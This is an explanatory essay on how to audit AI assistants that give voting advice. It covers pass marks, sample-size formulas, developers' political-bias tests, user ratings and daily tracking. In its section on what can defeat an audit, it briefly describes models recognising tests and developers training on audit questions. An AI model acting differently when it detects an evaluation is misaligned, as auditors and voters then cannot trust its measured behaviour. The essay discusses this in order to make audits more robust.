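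A model's answers can change with the language of the statements, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) asked open models for their own views on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements in German and English. One model gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English. Switching languages moved the models' positions on a left-right scale by 3.5 percentage points on average. A shift in the models' own views doesn't show that their recommendations change too, but it is reason enough to check. Native speakers should compare the translations first, because mistranslating "allow" as "ban" could look like an effect of the language.

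The longer conversations need a script. The simulated voter can reveal her views a few at a time, mention an irrelevant fact such as her job, and ask again if the assistant refuses. She can also object to the result without giving a reason. If the assistant then names another party, it has changed its answer even though her views have not changed.

### What to measure

The pass marks here are a matter of judgement, and an auditor could defend stricter or looser ones.

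| Measure | What the auditor counts | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Party-derived profiles matched with their own party | At least 95% for every party |
| Unsupported matches | Survey profiles matched with a party that comes first under none of the published formulas | At most 5% |
| Recommendation rate | Each party's share of survey profiles, against its lowest and highest share under the formulas | At most 3 points outside that range |
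| Ties | Tied profiles for which the assistant reports a tie | At least 90%, with an even split among the rest |
| Stability | Profiles that get the same answer twice | At least 95% |
| Refusals | Difference in refusal rates between left-wing and right-wing profiles | At most 3 points |
| Presentation | Words, sources and criticisms for each party | At most 10% from the average |

The assistant has to pass the recovery test for each party separately, because a high average can hide a failure on one party. An assistant that always recovered 14 of 15 parties and never recovered the last would still average 93%.

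Using a range of formulas keeps the assistant from failing just because the auditor chose a particular distance measure. For example, if the published formulas had matched between 20% and 24% of Atkinson and Saproza's German voters with the AfD, Gemini's 29% would have been 5 points above the range. Sampling error is only about 1.1 points either way with 6,022 voters, so it wouldn't explain the gap.

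The count of unsupported matches is the most direct measure of steering in the list, because it compares the answer each voter received with her own views. The auditor should report which parties gain and lose from these matches, since a rate of 4% is more worrying if all the matches favor one party than if they are spread evenly.

Refusals affect every other percentage. GPT-5 Mini named Japan's governing LDP for 4.6% of the voters who gave no opinion, but it refused to answer more than half of them. It named the party for about 10% of those it did answer. The auditor should publish both figures and, as Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) do in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, treat a refusal to engage separately from bias in the answers.

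Tone is harder to measure than length, and many researchers now use a second language model to judge it. This is cheap, but the grader can be biased or inaccurate. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models identified far-left content with 19.2% accuracy and far-right content with only 2.0%. A grader may also prefer whichever text it reads first. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimates this effect by running each comparison in both orders. An auditor can do the same, replace party names with letters before grading, and have people from different parties check a sample.

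If an assistant sends confirmed answers to a fixed calculator, anyone can rerun the calculation. The audit should therefore focus on how the assistant turns the voter's words into answers, where most of the risk lies. If the model misreads responses to 2% of statements and voters don't notice, 45% of people who respond to 30 statements will have at least one wrong answer. The auditor should check whether those errors help one party.

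### How many profiles are enough

Suppose an assistant recommends party A to half of the profiles. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

where p is the recommendation rate and n the number of independent profiles. With 200 profiles and a rate of 50%, this comes to about 7 points either way. That is enough to catch a chatbot that names two parties in over half of its answers when they should get 13%, but far too rough for a limit of 3 points.

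Comparing two groups takes more. Suppose the auditor gives real party names to one group of profiles and invented names to another, and wants to detect a rise from 20% to 25%. The number of profiles in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 profiles per group. Detecting a difference of 10 points, from 20% to 30%, would take only about 290 per group.

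Detecting a gap in refusal rates takes a similar number of profiles. An auditor would need about 940 on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a gap like GPT-5 Mini's in Japan (21% against 16%).

Testing many parties requires even more profiles. If the auditor tests 15 parties separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 15. Telling 20% from 25% then takes about 1,980 profiles per group.

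Testing both versions on the same profiles requires fewer profiles than using two separate groups. Suppose an auditor gives the assistant 400 voter profiles twice, once with party A's programme under A's own name and once with it under B's. For 40 profiles, the programme wins only under A's name, and for 20 it wins only under B's. The other 340 results don't change. If names had no effect, chance would move about as many profiles in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. A's name gives the programme a net gain of 20 profiles in 400, or 5 percentage points. With this much switching, about 470 profiles give 80% power to detect an effect of that size, compared with 1,090 in each of two separate groups.

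Repeating the same profiles is no substitute for finding more of them. If one voter gets party A ten times, that says a lot about how the assistant treats her but nothing about her neighbour. The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between two runs of the same profile:

effective number = (profiles × runs) ÷ ( 1 + (runs − 1) × ρ )

With 200 profiles, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.8, the 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 244 independent ones. The margin of error at a 50% rate is 6.3 points, but treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give 2.2. The auditor can avoid this mistake by averaging each profile's runs and counting the profile once.

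A few repeats are still necessary to measure stability. But with 2,000 prompts, running 1,600 different profiles and repeating 400 of them once would be far more informative than running 200 profiles ten times each.

### What developers already measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, and both published their methods in autumn 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
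| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| Comparison | Five versions of a question, from charged liberal to charged conservative | The same kind of request from two opposing sides |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main score | Bias from 0 to 1, lower is better | Even-handedness in per cent, higher is better |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's charged language, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. One neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and a charged conservative version of it begins "Our country is being invaded".

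The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero. Strongly charged liberal prompts biased the models' answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses about subjects like recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

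Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a model two opposing requests, such as one for Democratic and one for Republican healthcare policy, and checks whether it helps equally with both. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores are not fully comparable, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them.

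Each company used its own model as the grader, which looks like a conflict of interest. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 grade a sample too, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap between the graders was for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that didn't do what the user had asked. The overall agreement suggests that the grading is consistent, but both models could still miss the same problems.

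Anthropic has repeated the test with later models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% in April 2026. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of its answers in the app, up from 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. With scores this close to 100%, the test can show little further improvement. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores.

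These tests are useful, and Anthropic's is public, so outsiders can rerun it. But neither measures whether voters are directed to the party that best fits their views. An assistant could recommend the best-known left-wing party to everyone on the left and the best-known right-wing party to everyone on the right, always in three polite paragraphs with one caveat. It would appear even-handed in a comparison of left-wing and right-wing prompts, but would make much the same mistake as the Dutch chatbots did with voters who matched the CDA.

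The tests also focus on American politics, where most questions have two familiar sides, and include no rule for choosing each party's counterpart when there are 15 parties. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, and Anthropic graded single replies. Anthropic has since added longer election conversations, with 12 scenarios run ten times each. These test whether Claude will help with abuses such as cloning a politician's voice, so they don't cover matching either. An auditor could still borrow the format, with more scenarios and fewer repeats.

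### Asking people whether an answer is slanted

Another approach leaves the judgement to users. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to compare the answers head to head and judge their political slant without knowing which model wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each. Ratings by the same person are related, so they need the same statistical care as repeated runs.

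Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, users thought the answers from nearly all the models leaned left, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

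Hiding the models' names was a sensible precaution. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald et al., 2026) found that people's ratings of a model reflect what they expect of it more than how it performs. Someone who thinks of Grok as right-wing might read the same paragraph differently with Grok's name above it.

An audit of voting advice could ask each party's supporters to rate how fairly the assistant describes their own party and its rivals. They would notice a sneering adjective that a word count would miss. They are much less likely to notice a wrong match, because few voters know every party's programme. A correct match can also look slanted to someone who dislikes the party it names. User ratings can therefore help measure how the assistant presents parties, but they can't replace checking its matches against voters' views.

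### The same questions every day

A single audit describes an assistant during one week, but campaigns last for months. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. These came from 573 base questions, each asked in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican" at the start.

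The design has useful controls. Some questions, such as how the election process works, should have had stable answers, while others depended on the campaign. A third group of 32 questions, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, had nothing to do with the election. If only the campaign answers change, the cause may be the news or a new election safeguard, but if all the answers change on the same day, something in the model or the test has changed.

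The researchers found sudden, lasting shifts on three dates. OpenAI's release of a new version of GPT-4o explains the shift on 2 October. They found no clear cause for the shifts on 3 and 24 September, which appeared even in models without internet access. The changes were mostly small, but they still matter. For example, on 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted Kamala Harris's favourability and added that it "still reflects a net unfavorable rating". A day later, the model's comment had changed to "still reflects the challenges she faces in public perception".

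The researchers requested the same dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so pinning the version may not be enough to keep the answers the same. But the 3 September shift appeared in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so a silent update by one company is an unlikely explanation. The researchers switched to a new Perplexity model around the same day, and a change elsewhere in their own software might have contributed. An auditor should log the versions of her own software as carefully as the assistant's.

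Answers also varied from day to day at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Many were still identical or nearly identical, so Cen and colleagues treated the daily answers as highly correlated and did not use the number of answers to claim greater certainty.

To save on output, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. As a result, many answers from models with web search ended before they reached the point, which made them look more alike than they were. The same cut-off could make an unstable assistant look stable in an audit of voting advice.

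The study cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Each OpenAI request cost less than one cent. An audit with seven versions of 1,100 profiles would need 7,700 conversations. Longer answers and web searches cost more, but money shouldn't be the main obstacle.

### What can defeat an audit

An auditor can catch silent updates more easily by running a small fixed set of profiles every day. Suppose that 30 of 200 profiles normally get a different party from the day before, about the rate at which Gemini changed its answers in Germany. The number would reach 45 or more by chance on fewer than one day in 200, so a jump of that size should trigger a new full audit.

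The programming interface (API), through which software sends prompts directly to a model, can give different answers from the app that voters use, because the app adds a system prompt and sometimes other safeguards. On another sensitive subject, suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's September system card reports that Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in long conversations 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time in the app. The app may also answer with a different model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article by DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts from Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, while the API refused them. An outside tester using the API could therefore record a refusal where an app user would have received an answer from another model.

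Cen and colleagues left out the apps because they limit the number of questions and past chats could affect later ones. Avoiding that would have required new accounts every day. A practical compromise is to run the full audit through the API and a few hundred of the same profiles in the app. If the results disagree, the claim about the app fails, even if the API results are good.

A fresh account isn't typical either. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and personal instructions, and assistants may also remember earlier conversations. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o reacted more to a user's stated party than to other personal details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary of the healthcare debate began with Republican priorities for a self-described Republican and Democratic ones for a Democrat. The auditor can create accounts with left-wing, right-wing and non-political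 histories, then give them identical profiles. Volunteers could also run a few profiles from their own accounts, though their chat histories are private and they may not be typical users.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A prompt that lists thirty numbered opinions and ends with "Answer with one party name" doesn't look much like a message from a voter. Anthropic's September system card has a section on "verbalized grader awareness", meaning cases where a model mentions in its reasoning that something may be grading it. Rewriting some profiles as ordinary messages, with hesitation and spelling mistakes, would help disguise the test. If the assistant matches these voters less well than the ones in questionnaire form, it may have recognised the questionnaires as a test, or it may interpret ordinary language less accurately. To help tell which, the auditor can ask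 the assistant to list each voter's opinions before matching her.

Developers could also train a model on the audit's questions, deliberately or by accident. Keeping some profiles secret helps only until the first run, because the prompts pass through the developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, declined to give Claude Fable 5 its private questions because Anthropic would have retained them. An auditor of voting advice can instead draw new profiles from a large survey each time and keep the method the same.

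### Who should audit, and when

A university, an electoral commission or a data protection authority could run the audit, provided it discloses who pays, but neither the developer nor a party should. The parties should be able to check their recorded positions and object to the tied profiles before testing begins, but not veto the results. Anthropic says it is working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations. That is welcome, though an auditor the company didn't choose would be more convincing.

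In *AI's Political Architecture*, Free Systems points out that the Trump administration wants AI "free from ideological bias" but hasn't said how to define or measure that bias. Until better tools exist, executives effectively decide their models' political direction. A public protocol would at least let others test the results.

An audit should publish:

- the dated protocol, the formulas and any later changes to them
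- the party positions, the prompts and the code
- the product, version, settings, language and date of every run
- every answer, including refusals and errors
- each measure separately, with its margin of error

An unusual set of political answers in a survey profile can identify a person even without a name. The auditor can release invented profiles with similar patterns and let other researchers apply to see the originals.

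Separate measures matter because a single failure rate can combine different problems. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show how often an answer favoured a candidate, because a weak source alone could count as a failure.

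The first full audit should start once the parties have published their programmes and the list of candidates is final, and its results should be out before most people vote. The auditor should repeat it if the company changes the model or the system prompt, or if the daily profiles jump. Since a full audit takes time, the auditor and the company should agree beforehand on what happens if the assistant fails in the last week before the election. The simplest remedy is to switch off party matching and send voters to a voting advice application until the assistant passes.
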